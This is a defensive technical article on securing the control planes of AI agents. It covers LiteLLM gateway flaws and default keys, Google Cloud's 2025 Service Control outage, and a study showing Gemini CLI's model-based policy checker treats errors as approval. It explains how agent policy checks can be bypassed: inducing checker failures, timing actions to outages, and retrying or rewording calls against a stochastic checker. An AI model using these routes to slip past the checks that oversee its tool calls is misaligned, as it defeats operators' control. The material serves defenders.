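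Wiz provides some independent support. Shriki reports attacks using the same flaw on Wiz's honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* adds that activity on the honeypots included cryptocurrency mining and attempts to extract credentials from running AI systems. These attacks are good evidence that attackers are trying to exploit the flaw, but they don't show how many real gateways attackers entered.

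CISA had listed LiteLLM flaws before September. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, records one from 8 May that let attackers interfere with database queries. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports another in June. The September listing covers neither CVE-2026-35029 nor CVE-2026-59823. CISA's assessment of CVE-2026-35029 on the day of publication found no exploitation.

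Many attackers would not have needed any of these flaws. Wiz scanned 3,074 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% of them, about 295, accepted a default master key or required no login. The master key gives administrator access. If an operator had configured no authentication, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator, a default that its developers have since changed. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* recorded attackers trying the default key.

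In LiteLLM's account of CVE-2026-35029, Dholakia and Jaffer stress that the attacker must already have a valid key. That is true of the flaw itself, but it is less reassuring for gateways with the default key, since everyone already has that key.

The scan did not reach gateways inside company networks, so it cannot support an estimate for LiteLLM as a whole. Operators of those gateways may be more careful, since they kept them off the internet, or they may trust the internal network enough to have left the default key in place. The 9.6% figure also counts open gateways regardless of what they contained. Some may be forgotten test installations with no provider keys, and others may be decoys that accept the default key on purpose.

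The other 90% were not necessarily safe. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2026-59822 worked on hundreds of gateways on the internet, and a strong master key does not protect against that flaw.

### Separating administration from everyday use

Red Hat's advice for CVE-2026-35029, included in the MITRE entry, is to let only trusted networks reach the gateway. This keeps out strangers, but the temporary worker at the shop is already on a trusted network. It is better to put the administrative functions on their own network. A filter in front of the gateway can accept model requests from the whole office but administrative requests from only a few machines. LiteLLM's developers suggest the same kind of filter for CVE-2026-59822. In their advisory, which DepScope copies, they tell operators who cannot upgrade to block the tool endpoint.

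Administrators also need accounts that they use only for administration, ideally in a login system outside the gateway. CVE-2026-35029 let attackers overwrite the administrator's password because the gateway kept it among the settings that the flaw exposed. The administrator role also needs this protection because LiteLLM lets administrators submit code that filters prompts and responses, and Shriki found that such code could take over the whole host (CVE-2026-59821). Wiz also found that LiteLLM can forward requests to any address, including internal ones from which an attacker can obtain the host's cloud credentials. The developers do not regard this as a vulnerability and have not changed it, so operators have to restrict the gateway's outgoing connections themselves.

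Every administrative function needs a permission check, and a repair can easily miss some, as LiteLLM's did. Version 1.83.0 added the administrator check to the function behind CVE-2026-35029. Two other functions, which tested a connection to a new tool server before saving it, still accepted any valid key and let the caller run commands on the host. LiteLLM fixed those in version 1.83.7, and this was the flaw CISA listed in June. Obsidian Security then described a chain of three vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.9, that could give an ordinary account full control. According to The Hacker News, the first release with the complete fix was 1.83.14-stable, from 2 May.

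A safer design refuses every request unless the programmers have explicitly opened that function to ordinary users. If they forget to list a function, ordinary users are locked out of it instead of being able to take over the gateway through it. Operators can test this by calling each administrative function from a read-only account on a test system, and should repeat the test after each upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point recommends verifying permissions in practice for this reason.

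Even a correct role check depends on the login that precedes it. Help Net Security reports that a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses, could let attackers reach the two connection-testing functions without a key. A separate administration network would still have blocked most of those attackers.

### Settings that change only by redeployment

The strictest defence is to prevent live changes to the gateway's settings. The gateway reads them from a reviewed file at start-up and has no permission to alter them, so any change requires a new deployment. However, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-35029 in LiteLLM, reproduced by OSV (2026), no configuration setting works around the flaw. Operators who could not upgrade therefore had to restrict who received keys or block the function from outside.

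Redeployment is slow when staff need to cut off a stolen key immediately. A reasonable compromise is to let the running service accept changes that reduce access, such as revoking a key or lowering a budget, and to require redeployment for anything that adds access.

This shifts some of the risk to the deployment process. On 24 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the main download site for Python software. They contained code to steal credentials and stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to Clubic. A deployment process that always installed the newest version could have fetched one of them. Installing only a version and hash that staff had approved would have prevented this.

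### Detecting drift and replacing keys

Configuration drift is any difference between the settings a service is using and the version that staff reviewed. A monitoring program can compare the two every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ. SentinelOne, a security company, lists unexpected changes to LiteLLM's configuration files or environment variables among the signs of an attack through CVE-2026-35029. The comparison must include the settings in the gateway's memory and database, because the attack leaves the reviewed file unchanged. It should also run on another machine, because an attacker who can run code in the gateway can make it report the approved settings.

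An attacker can still change a setting, copy the keys and change it back between two comparisons. A log of every change, which the gateway sends to a separate machine as it happens, would show this. Neither method detects attacks that use CVE-2026-59822 or CVE-2026-59823, because they don't require changing the settings. For the authentication bypass, CyberExperts recommends searching the tool logs for tokens that never matched a real LiteLLM key.

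Upgrading the gateway does not cancel a key that someone has already copied. If there is any sign of unauthorised access, the operator has to replace the provider keys, the tool credentials, the database password and the master key. This should happen after the upgrade, because an attacker who still has access can copy the new keys. Some operators first have to find out that they run LiteLLM, because it comes inside other products. The MITRE entry for CVE-2026-35029, for example, lists updates for Red Hat's Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI.

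Operators can also limit in advance how much damage one stolen key can do. The shop could get a separate provider key for each application and set each key's spending limit with the provider, so that an attacker who controls the gateway cannot raise it. It could also run the refund tool behind a second gateway that does not accept the marketing team's keys. The temporary worker's key would then have given access to the settings for product descriptions, but not to those for refunds.

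## When the policy service goes down: Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

A control plane can also stop working without an attacker. Google Cloud rents computing power and storage to companies. On 12 June 2025, the software that checks requests to it crashed in every region, and many of Google's services rejected customers' requests for up to three hours. The crash was an accident and had nothing to do with AI agents in particular, but Google published an account of what happened when a service that checks policy on every request went down. The policy engine behind a company's agents can fail in the same way.

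### How one faulty record stopped the checks worldwide

The program that failed was Service Control. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes it as the core of the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota, the limit on a customer's usage. Each region runs its own copy with its own policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, policy changes reach all of these databases almost instantly.

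On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It installed the code one region at a time, which normally reveals a fault before it spreads. But only a certain kind of policy could trigger the code, and no such policy existed yet, so the code reached every region without running.

At about 10.45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a value that wasn't there. It had no error handling for this case, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

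Google's engineers began working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes they had used the new check's emergency switch to turn it off everywhere, and smaller regions then began to recover. In some larger regions, notably us-central-1, all the restarting copies of Service Control read from the database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

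The outage disrupted other companies' services. Ventrata's customers had trouble with orders and payments at its web checkout. Persona, which verifies people's identities online, reported in *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) that the outage had affected its verifications. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, most programs that were already running kept serving their users, but their owners had difficulty inspecting, changing or repairing them. Google's status page was also down, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

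*Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, recorded timeouts and "service unavailable" errors at Fitbit, while Spotify consistently returned "unauthorised". ThousandEyes concludes that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a lack of permission. That is possible, but Google's report mentions only crashes, and ThousandEyes also notes that the type of error depended partly on how each service handled a failed check. In either case, "unauthorised" could mean that a policy had refused the request or that the check had failed, and the error did not show which.

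### Refusing calls or letting them through

Google promised to split Service Control into parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails. Whether that is the right remedy depends on what the check protects.

If a policy check fails closed, an outage of the policy engine also stops the business. When the online shop's engine goes down, the support agent cannot refund $60 for a broken lamp and the warehouse agent cannot book a delivery, even though the rules allow both. An attacker who can crash the engine can stop the shop's work but cannot take money from the shop that way.

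With a fail-open check, the shop keeps working, but refunds go unchecked, so the refund agent can pay $60,000 as easily as $60 until the engine returns. An attacker may be able to cause an outage, which makes failing open less tolerable than it might be if outages were always accidents.

Envoy, a program that passes network traffic between services, has an external authorisation filter that asks a separate service whether to allow each request. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-23324* (2024) describes how a client could send a request that made this check fail. If the operator had set the filter to fail open, Envoy then let the request through. NVD's *CVE-2023-27488* lists an earlier flaw of the same kind, which could also keep requests out of the logs. Envoy's developers fixed both flaws, and Tenable's *CVE-2023-27488* (2023) gives turning fail-open off as a workaround for the earlier one. In these attacks,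 the authorisation service stayed up and failed only for the attacker's requests.

A simple comparison of costs shows when failing open makes sense. Let p be the share of calls that the policy would refuse, H the harm from releasing one of them, and D the cost of refusing a legitimate call. During an outage, failing open is cheaper if

p × H < (1 − p) × D, that is, if p < D / (H + D).

Suppose that delaying a legitimate refund costs the shop $1 in staff time and an improper refund costs it $5,000. Failing open then saves money only if fewer than about one call in 5,000 is improper. For a quota check, one request over the limit might cost a cent in computing, while turning away a customer still costs $1. Failing open is then cheaper even if 99% of requests are over the limit, at least until the extra traffic overloads the service.

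Google gives the same advice to companies that use Service Control for their own quotas. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* tells them to accept all requests when the quota check is unavailable, because most customers normally stay below their limits and a failure of the limiter should not take the service down. For Service Control in general, Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* says that a service that cannot reach it may either accept or reject requests.

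The incident report's promise to fail open is therefore sound for quota checks but would be dangerous for permission checks, since an outage could then expose one customer's data to another. Google does not spell out this distinction, but separating the checks at least allows quota checks to fail open and permission checks to fail closed.

An operator can have reasons other than money for making an exception. A bank's agent that blocks stolen cards does more damage by stopping than by occasionally blocking the wrong card, so its operator might let that one action continue without a check while the policy service is down.

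### What 99.9% availability allows

Suppose the shop's agents make one million tool calls a day, evenly spaced, and the policy engine is available 99.9% of the time. The number of calls that arrive while it is down is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 a day.

The check is down for only 86 seconds a day, but about 1,000 calls arrive in that time. The shop refuses them all if the check fails closed, though most are legitimate, and runs them all unchecked if it fails open.

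However, outages are not spread evenly across days. An engine could meet the same target over a year with a single failure of 8 hours and 45 minutes and no other downtime. An outage as long as Google's in us-central-1 would affect about 111,000 of the shop's calls in one morning.

The average is most misleading when an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose a fraudster can get the agent to propose 100 forbidden refunds a day, and the check fails open. If the fraudster doesn't know when the engine is down and spreads the attempts across the day, 0.1% of them succeed, or one every ten days. If the fraudster knows and sends all 100 during those 86 seconds, they all succeed. The shop then loses 1,000 times as much, even though the engine is just as reliable. Fraudsters can learn the timing from a public status page.

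A fraudster who can make individual checks fail, as with the Envoy flaws, may cause no measurable downtime. If 100 checks fail in a day of one million calls, the engine's success rate is still 99.99%, which is better than its target. Operators should therefore set an alarm on the number of calls allowed through without an answer from the engine.

### Local engines, old policies and separate rules for each action

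Operators have options besides stopping everything or allowing everything. The simplest is to make outages rarer by running a policy engine next to each agent. Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs* recommends this arrangement for OPA, which by default keeps all the rules and data it needs in memory. If the network fails, the shop's engines stop receiving updates but can still make decisions. If one engine crashes, only the agent beside it loses its policy checks.

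Local policy engines would not have prevented Google's outage. Service Control already ran separately in each region with its own database, and every copy crashed because they all received the same record. Local engines do not depend on a shared network connection, but they can still all fail if they load the same faulty policy.

A local engine that cannot get updates has to rely on its last-known-good policy, the most recent one that it verified and loaded. According to Cerbos' *Health probes*, the Cerbos policy engine also keeps using its current bundle if it loses its connection to the policy source, and still reports that it is ready to serve. An operator who watches only that report won't notice that the rules are getting old, so Cerbos provides a separate measurement of the connection.

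An old policy becomes riskier with time, because an engine that misses an update lowering the refund ceiling keeps applying the old $500 ceiling, as in a freeze attack. An expiry date in the signed bundle would limit the policy's age. Open Policy Agent's documentation describes no such limit for bundles, so the shop would have to add one. A one-hour limit would have stopped its agents partway through an outage as long as Google's. A four-hour limit would have kept them working, but an attacker who cut the engines off could also have kept the $500 ceiling in force for four hours. The shop could reasonably set the limit at four hours for looking up orders and one hour for refunds.

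The last-known-good policy is useful only if the engine still has it when the new one turns out to be faulty. OPA keeps it when a new bundle is damaged or has an invalid signature. Google's faulty record was harder to catch because the database accepted it, and Service Control crashed only when it used the record. An engine can guard against this by testing the new policy on a few sample decisions in a separate process before replacing the old one.

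Another option is to make the agent read-only during an outage. The support agent could look up a customer's order and explain that refunds will be late, but could not issue any. This is safer than failing open, but reading can still expose salaries or addresses, and a request for a web page can leak private data in its URL. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which reads to allow.

A more precise version sets a rule for each action. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives an example for admission webhooks, which are outside services that check proposed changes to a Kubernetes system before it accepts them. In the example, most changes go ahead if the webhook fails, but changes to access permissions do not. The stricter rule has an emergency exemption, called "breakglass", for users with a special permission.

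The shop could follow the same pattern by allowing order lookups, queuing refunds and refusing any change to a payout account. When the engine is running again, it should check every queued refund as if it were new, because the rules or the order may have changed. The fallback rules have to be in the enforcement point, since the engine is unavailable when they apply. They need the same protection as the policy bundle, because an attacker who can change "refuse" to "allow" there could change a payout account during the next outage.

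### Slow answers and empty answers

A slow policy engine can also cause trouble, because the enforcement point treats a check as failed if it does not get an answer within a set time. Envoy waits 200 milliseconds by default, according to Envoy's *External Authorization*, and Kubernetes waits 10 seconds.

At the shop's rate of about 12 calls a second, if the engine went down, a 10-second limit would leave roughly 116 calls waiting at any moment, while a 200-millisecond limit would leave two or three. The short limit suits tool calls better, but it also turns a brief slowdown into a series of failures. If the check fails open, an attacker can bypass it by slowing the engine for a fraction of a second, without having to crash it.

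Some agent software may let calls through when the policy service is down, even if the operator never chose that behaviour. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run a hook that sends event details to a web address. According to Claude Code Guide's *HTTP Hooks*, an unofficial manual, the agent continues if that address does not respond in time, cannot be reached or returns an error. A company that used such a hook to consult its policy engine would therefore have a fail-open check. Because the manual is unofficial, anyone who relies on this kind of hook should test the behaviour by disconnecting the server.

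An engine can also answer promptly without giving a decision. According to Styra's *Preview API*, which documents part of a commercial version of OPA, the server returns the status code for success, 200, but no result when a program asks about a rule that doesn't exist. A misspelt rule name is enough to cause this. If the shop's enforcement point checks only the status code, it will release the refund. It will also release it if the programmers wrote "stop the call if the result is false", because a missing result is not false. A safe enforcement point releases a call only if the result is exactly true.

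Autumn, a billing service for software companies, also offers a check that fails open. According to Autumn's *Fail open*, the check does this after server errors, network failures and timeouts, but not after errors that indicate a mistake in the customer's own request, such as an invalid key. Google is more lenient in its advice on quotas, and tells services to log any unexpected error and accept the request. Autumn's distinction is better for most purposes, because a mistake in the request will remain after an outage ends, and a fail-open check could hide it for months. A payment check should refuse the payment after either kind of error.

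### Starting before any policy has arrived

A newly started engine has no last-known-good policy in memory. If it answers requests before its first bundle arrives, it has no rules to apply, and the enforcement point may get the same empty answer it would get for a misspelt rule. This happens more often than a large outage, because cloud systems start and stop copies of a program all day as traffic changes.

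The usual safeguard is to send an engine no calls until it reports that it is ready. Cerbos does this only after loading its first bundle. OPA's health check covers whether bundles are active only if the operator sets an optional parameter, which Styra's *Class HealthRequest* lists. Open Policy Agent recommends including bundles in the check. Without the parameter, the check can succeed while the engine has no rules.

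This creates a different problem if the bundle server is down, because new engines then never become ready. OPA can save each bundle to disk and load it at the next start, but the operator has to turn this on. By default, OPA saves the copy in a folder under the program's working directory, so a container that loses its files on restart loses the saved bundle too. The operator can avoid this by choosing permanent storage.

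The saved copy can also be older than the rules the engine was using before it restarted, because OPA does not save delta bundles. Suppose the shop sends a full bundle in the morning with a ceiling of $500 and a delta bundle at noon that lowers it to $100. An engine that restarts at one o'clock without reaching the server will load the morning's bundle and allow $500 again. Changes that reduce access should therefore go out as full bundles, at least where engines save them to disk.

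### Defaults in OPA, Envoy and Kubernetes

| Product | If the check cannot be completed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPA | The program that asked OPA decides | The program that asked OPA decides |
| Envoy's external authorisation filter | Refuses the request | 200 milliseconds |
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Refuses the request | 10 seconds (operators can choose 1 to 30) |

OPA has no fail-open or fail-closed default for calls because it is only the policy engine. If it is down, the code that queried it determines whether the call goes ahead. A developer who writes that code for an agent has to make the choice explicitly.

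Envoy and Kubernetes both fail closed by default. Operators can let requests through during an outage by changing failure_mode_allow from false to true in Envoy, or failurePolicy from Fail to Ignore in Kubernetes.

Other products that an operator installs can override these defaults. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run on Kubernetes, sets its own webhook to Ignore, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* for version 2.13. That setting is reasonable for a check that catches configuration mistakes, but an operator cannot rely on the platform's default and has to check each installed webhook's settings.

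Envoy can also apply its filter to only a fraction of requests, which lets staff introduce a new check gradually. If they forget to raise the fraction to 100%, the remaining requests never reach the authorisation service, even when it is working.

Envoy keeps separate counts of the requests it released because the check failed and those it released because the filter was off. Kubernetes also counts refusals caused by a failed check separately from refusals by the policy, so staff can tell whether to repair a server or look for an attacker. Higress' *External Authentication*, the documentation for a gateway plugin, describes an option that marks each request released during a failure. The shop's refund tool could then refuse every marked request, while its order lookup could accept them and keep a list for later review.

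### Releasing policies in stages

Google released its new code gradually but its new policy data everywhere at once. In its incident report, Google promises to roll out replicated data in stages, with enough time to detect problems. A bad policy can crash a policy engine just as faulty code can, so policy changes should be released with the same caution as code.

If the shop has 200 engines, it could send a new bundle to two of them, wait 15 minutes, send it to 20, wait again, and then send it to the rest. If the bundle crashes the engines, the first stage affects about 1% of calls. This delays the change by half an hour, which matters when staff lower the ceiling to stop a wave of fraud. In such emergencies, the shop could shorten each wait to one minute, but skipping the stages would be a mistake because a hurried change is more likely to contain an error.

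Each stage of a rollout also has to exercise what has changed, and Google's rollout did not exercise the new code. The shop should replay recorded tool calls against the new bundle, including refunds just below and just above the ceiling, and compare the decisions with the expected ones.

Much of this can happen before the bundle leaves the shop's systems. A validation program can reject a bundle with a blank ceiling, a negative amount or a missing list of accounts. It should also load the bundle into the engine version used in production, because a file can meet every formal requirement and still trigger a fault in the code that reads it.

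New engine code similarly needs a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for selected users first. Google wrote that it would have caught the fault in staging if the new quota check had had a flag. It now promises to put flags on all changes to critical programs and to keep them off by default.

The last of Google's repairs concerns the slow recovery in us-central-1. Programs that all crash together also restart together, and if each one tries again at fixed intervals, they go on overloading the database at the same moments. Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide recommends that callers wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random amount, but Service Control itself did not do this properly. One way is to wait

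2ⁿ + r seconds after failure number n, with r chosen at random between 0 and 2ⁿ.

After the fifth failure, each engine waits between 32 and 64 seconds, so the shop's 200 engines would send about six requests a second to the bundle server instead of 200 at once.

### Practising for an outage

Operators can't be sure that a system set to refuse calls during an outage will do so until they test it by causing one. Google does this with its quota check. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference page, services must fail open on certain server errors, and Google may send these errors deliberately so that no service comes to depend on the check. A service that breaks this rule will therefore fail briefly and often, when the cause is easy to find, rather than for the first time in a real outage.

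This works well for quotas because letting a few extra requests through costs almost nothing. Deliberate errors in the refund check would refuse real customers, so the shop should run most of its drills on a test system with simulated payments. A useful set of drills would be:

- Stop the engine, then make it answer more slowly than the time limit allows. The enforcement point should refuse refunds in both cases.
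- Return a successful response with no decision in it. The refund should not go through.
- Restart an engine while the bundle server is off. It should load the saved bundle or accept no calls.
- Deliver a bundle with a blank ceiling. The engine should keep its old one and raise an alarm.
- Keep the engine cut off until its policy reaches the age limit. Refunds should stop at that point.

Staff should run these drills again after every upgrade, since a new version can change how errors are handled without anyone touching the settings.

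The drills should include the tools staff would use to respond. During Google's outage, some customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud too. The shop's alarms should therefore run on a different system from its policy engine, and staff should be able to reach the emergency switch when that engine is down.

Google recovered by turning off the faulty quota check, which meant failing open manually. For refunds, the switch should instead return the engines to the previous bundle and keep payments blocked until that bundle has loaded. Staff under pressure to get the shop working again then have a quick option that keeps the $100 ceiling in place.

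## Errors that become permission: the policy check in Gemini CLI

A check can also fail open while every service is running, because of a few lines of error handling in the agent's program. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional safeguard in which a language model checks each proposed tool call against a security policy. If the model gives no usable answer, the program treats the call as allowed. Weng, Wang and colleagues found this in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026), a study of how agent programs handle model replies.

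### How the study compared code with its purpose

The researchers chose 40 open-source agents with more than 5,000 GitHub stars each. Each agent had to involve a model in its decisions and be able to call tools, change something or choose what ran next. The researchers excluded plain chatbots, demonstrations and general frameworks. They then searched 13.4 million lines of code and confirmed 496 call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

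For each call site, they drew up two lists of constraints, which they call contracts. The expected contract lists what the program must guarantee before the call, in the prompt and after the reply. For a policy check, one constraint might be that the program accepts only a recognised verdict. The implemented contract lists what the code actually guarantees.

AI agents did most of this work. One described the purpose of each call site, and another derived the expected contract from that description without seeing the code, because an analyst who has read the code tends to overlook whatever it leaves out. A third agent extracted the implemented contract, and a fourth compared the two:

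| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 2,699 expected constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The code enforces the constraint everywhere | 37% |
| Partial | The code covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | Nothing in the code corresponds to it | 15% |
| Conflicting | The code permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced | The code enforces it too late or too weakly | 4% |

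Fail-open handling accounted for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts (44%), and the 130 conflicts were about 2% of all the expected constraints. The study uses "fail-open" more broadly than access control does, for any program that replaces an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. One of its examples is JARVIS, an agent that takes any reply without a "yes" to mean that it needs no tool. This may spoil the answer, but it doesn't authorise any action. The 44% is therefore not the share of conflicts that let an unauthorised action through.

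The pattern is nonetheless common, with 146 cases in 30 of the 40 agents. Two of the researchers checked every verdict separately, and their agreement score was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, both started from the same verdicts proposed by a model, which made them more likely to agree than if each had judged the cases from scratch.

The programs checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but only 5.3% of all call sites satisfied their whole expected contract.

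### Five ways to allow a call and one way to deny it

Gemini CLI's policy enforcer sends the model a proposed tool call and the policy for that tool. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. The code can return a result at six points, five of which allow the call. It allows the call if the request fails or if the reply is empty or unparseable, so it can deny a call only after parsing a reply.

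If a tool has no policy, the enforcer uses the model to check the call against an empty one, so the model has no rule on which to base a denial.

Gemini CLI has two later guards that block the call if a checker throws an exception, the usual way for a program to signal that an operation has failed. But the enforcer catches every exception itself and returns an ordinary allow, so the failure looks like a completed check and neither guard blocks the call.

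Suppose the online shop's refund agent worked this way. It proposes a $60,000 refund, the request to the checking model fails, and the checker returns "allow". The next guard tests whether the checker crashed, finds that it did not, and releases the refund. The shop's log records an approval, so an auditor who searches it for errors will find none.

The set of possible decisions may have contributed to the mistake. The file that defines the interface for safety checkers lists allow, deny and ask the user, but has no value for an error (Google, 2025). A denial must include a reason, but an allow need not. If the enforcer used the same interface, a programmer who caught an exception had to choose among three wrong decisions. It would have been better not to catch the exception, because the guards could handle it.

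### Why an optional check might fail open

Gemini CLI's settings page lists a "context-aware security checker" that matches the study's description and is off by default. The page describes it as "an additional layer of protection against unintended actions". In its default mode, the agent also asks the user to approve tool calls. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes a separate mechanism that applies written rules from the user or an administrator.

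A developer could reasonably argue that when the extra check fails, users still have all the protection they had before they turned it on. They could add that blocking the call would make the agent less reliable for the users who had asked for more safety. This argument resembles the business case for letting calls through during an outage, except that here the other layers limit the harm.

It fails when those layers are absent. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves all actions automatically, and a user in this mode may have turned on the model's check instead of reviewing actions themselves. The check can then stop working without the user knowing.

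The availability argument is also weaker than it looks, because the enforcer can already prompt the user. Suppose the agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the check fails on 1% of them. Sending those calls to the user would add two questions a day, which is a small burden for a person at a keyboard. If the agent runs unattended, nobody can answer, so the program should block the call.

In its policy engine, Gemini CLI runs security checks on the directory that holds an administrator's rules, and ignores those rules if the checks fail. This prevents someone who can write to a badly protected directory from adding their own rules, but it also removes the administrator's prohibitions. For a company that relies on those prohibitions, an agent that refused to start would be safer.

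As of early October 2026, there was no known public response from Google to the study's finding. Anyone planning to rely on the check should first read the current code or test it.

### How many of these gaps an attacker could use

Weng and colleagues also tested which gaps mattered in running programs by tracing each one to the code that acted on the model's reply and checking whether a harmful value could reach it. Of the 146 cases of fail-open handling, 23 lay on paths that an attacker could exploit or a model's mistake could trigger. Enforcing the missing constraint would have interfered with the attack in only one of the 23, and it would have narrowed that path without closing it. Many of the missing checks were for things like empty replies, which are of no use to an attacker.

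This is reassuring about fail-open handling in general, but less so about policy checks. The researchers excluded any flaw that needs a non-default setting, which probably ruled out Gemini CLI's enforcer. They also required the harmful value to come from an attacker or a model's mistake. A lost network connection is neither, so their method could miss a check that fails open when the connection drops.

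Across all types of gap, the researchers found 60 distinct exploitable flaws and triggered 38 of them, then reported those 38 privately to the maintainers with patches. The tests used a single substitute model, so they show that these flaws can cause harm, but not how often they would with the models people normally use.

The study examined the source code of one version of each agent and no deployment records, so it can't show how many people have turned on Gemini CLI's check, how often the check's requests fail on their machines, or how many of the released calls were harmful. Estimating the harm would require logs that distinguish failed checks from approvals, and the enforcer's results don't.

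### A corrected check

The repair starts with a separate result for errors. The checker returns that result whenever it cannot reach a verdict, and the enforcement point releases a call only after an explicit allow:

```
check(call):
    policy = find_policy(call.tool)
    if policy is missing:            return ERROR
    verdict = ask_model(policy, call)
    if verdict is exactly "allow":     return ALLOW
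    if verdict is exactly "deny":      return DENY
    if verdict is exactly "ask_user":  return ASK_USER
    return ERROR

enforce(call):
    result = ERROR
    try:
        result = check(call)
    on exception or timeout:
        log the failure
    if result is ALLOW:
        run(call)
    else if result is ASK_USER and the user approves this call:
        run(call)
    else:
        block(call) and report the result
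```

The result starts as ERROR and stays that way if the check crashes or times out. If a programmer later adds another way for the check to end and forgets to set a result, the program will block calls instead of allowing them. When a user is present, the program could treat ERROR like ASK_USER, provided it tells the user the check has failed.

A missing policy counts as an error because the operator may have meant to leave the tool unrestricted or may have forgotten about it. Operators who want no restrictions on a tool can write an explicit rule allowing that.

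Returning DENY for every failure would be simpler and just as safe for the individual call, but staff could no longer tell refusals caused by errors from real denials, which Kubernetes counts separately. The agent needs this distinction too, because it can sensibly retry after a failed request but should abandon the action after a real denial.

Repairs of this kind are often small. Weng and colleagues wrote patches of between 1 and 366 lines for the 38 flaws they had triggered, each enforcing the missing constraint in code. All 38 original attacks then failed, and for 23 of the flaws they found no variant that still worked. The other 15 were harder to fix, in some cases because the program had to judge what a text means, which a fixed pattern can't do.

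### Testing the decision code with injected faults

Developers can rehearse failures in the code much as operators do in outage drills. In a fault-injection test, a small stand-in replaces the model and returns a chosen failure every time. Such a test needs no network or real model and takes a fraction of a second, so it can run after every change to the code. For the corrected check, a basic set would be:

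| What the test supplies | Expected result | Does the tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| No policy for the tool | Error | No |
| An exception or no reply in time | Error | No |
| An empty reply | Error | No |
| A paragraph of prose | Error | No |
| A verdict outside the permitted three | Error | No |
| "deny" | Deny | No |
| "ask_user", and the user declines | Ask the user | No |
| "allow" | Allow | Yes |

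The last row matters because a program that blocked everything would pass all the other tests.

Tests should cover the whole path from proposal to tool and record whether the tool ran. In Gemini CLI, a test of either later guard alone would have passed, because both block the call when a checker throws an exception. The fault appears only when the enforcer and the guards run together.

Skyvern is an agent that operates a web browser. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, its policy engine correctly denied a click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision. A developer who tested only the engine would have concluded that the protection worked, so catching this fault requires testing the whole path from the policy decision to the click.

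### When the checker is a language model

A model can return any text, unlike an ordinary policy engine, which returns one of a few fixed values. STORM, an agent that writes encyclopaedia-style articles, asks a model to reply "Yes." or "No." to whether a user's topic is appropriate. The code tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic after any other reply, including a lowercase "no". Unlike Gemini CLI, STORM rejects the topic if the request to the model fails.

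Comparing the reply strictly with a list of permitted verdicts prevents this. Searching it for the word "allow" would not, because "I cannot allow this" also contains the word. Many model services can also restrict replies to a fixed format, which reduces errors, but the program still has to check each reply. Developers often rely on the prompt instead. Weng and colleagues counted 268 constraints on the form of a reply that code could have checked but that were only stated in the prompt.

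A model may also refuse to judge a call. A refusal is neither permission nor a finding that the call breaks the policy, so it counts as an error. As with the Envoy flaws, someone may cause a model's failures deliberately, because the failures can depend on text the model reads, some of which an outsider may have written.

Even well-formed verdicts can vary, because the same model may deny a call once and allow it the next time. If a forbidden call has probability q of approval on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is

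1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 2%, this is 18% after 10 attempts and 45% after 30. A checker that is right 98% of the time therefore gives little protection against an agent that keeps trying. The program should store each denial and reapply it to the same call. It should also stop the task after a few denials, because an agent can slightly reword the same action.

Replacing the model can change the verdicts even if the code stays the same. Of the 22 flaws that Weng and colleagues failed to trigger, 15 stayed harmless because the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safety filter blocked it. A different model might produce it. Fault-injection tests can't detect this because they don't run the real model. Developers also need to test each new model several times on a set of permitted and forbidden calls.

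In another design, a model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. *Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a paper by two Google researchers, describes a framework called Conseca. The setting that turns on Gemini CLI's check, enableConseca, shares that name. In the framework, a model writes a policy for each task, using the user's request and other information that strangers can't easily alter. Code then compares every proposed call with the policy and refuses any call it doesn't allow. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the policy lets it send emails to colleagues but not delete any.

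The code always gives the same verdict for the same call and policy, and an email that the agent reads later cannot change the policy. If the model fails to produce a usable policy, the program can refuse to start the task.

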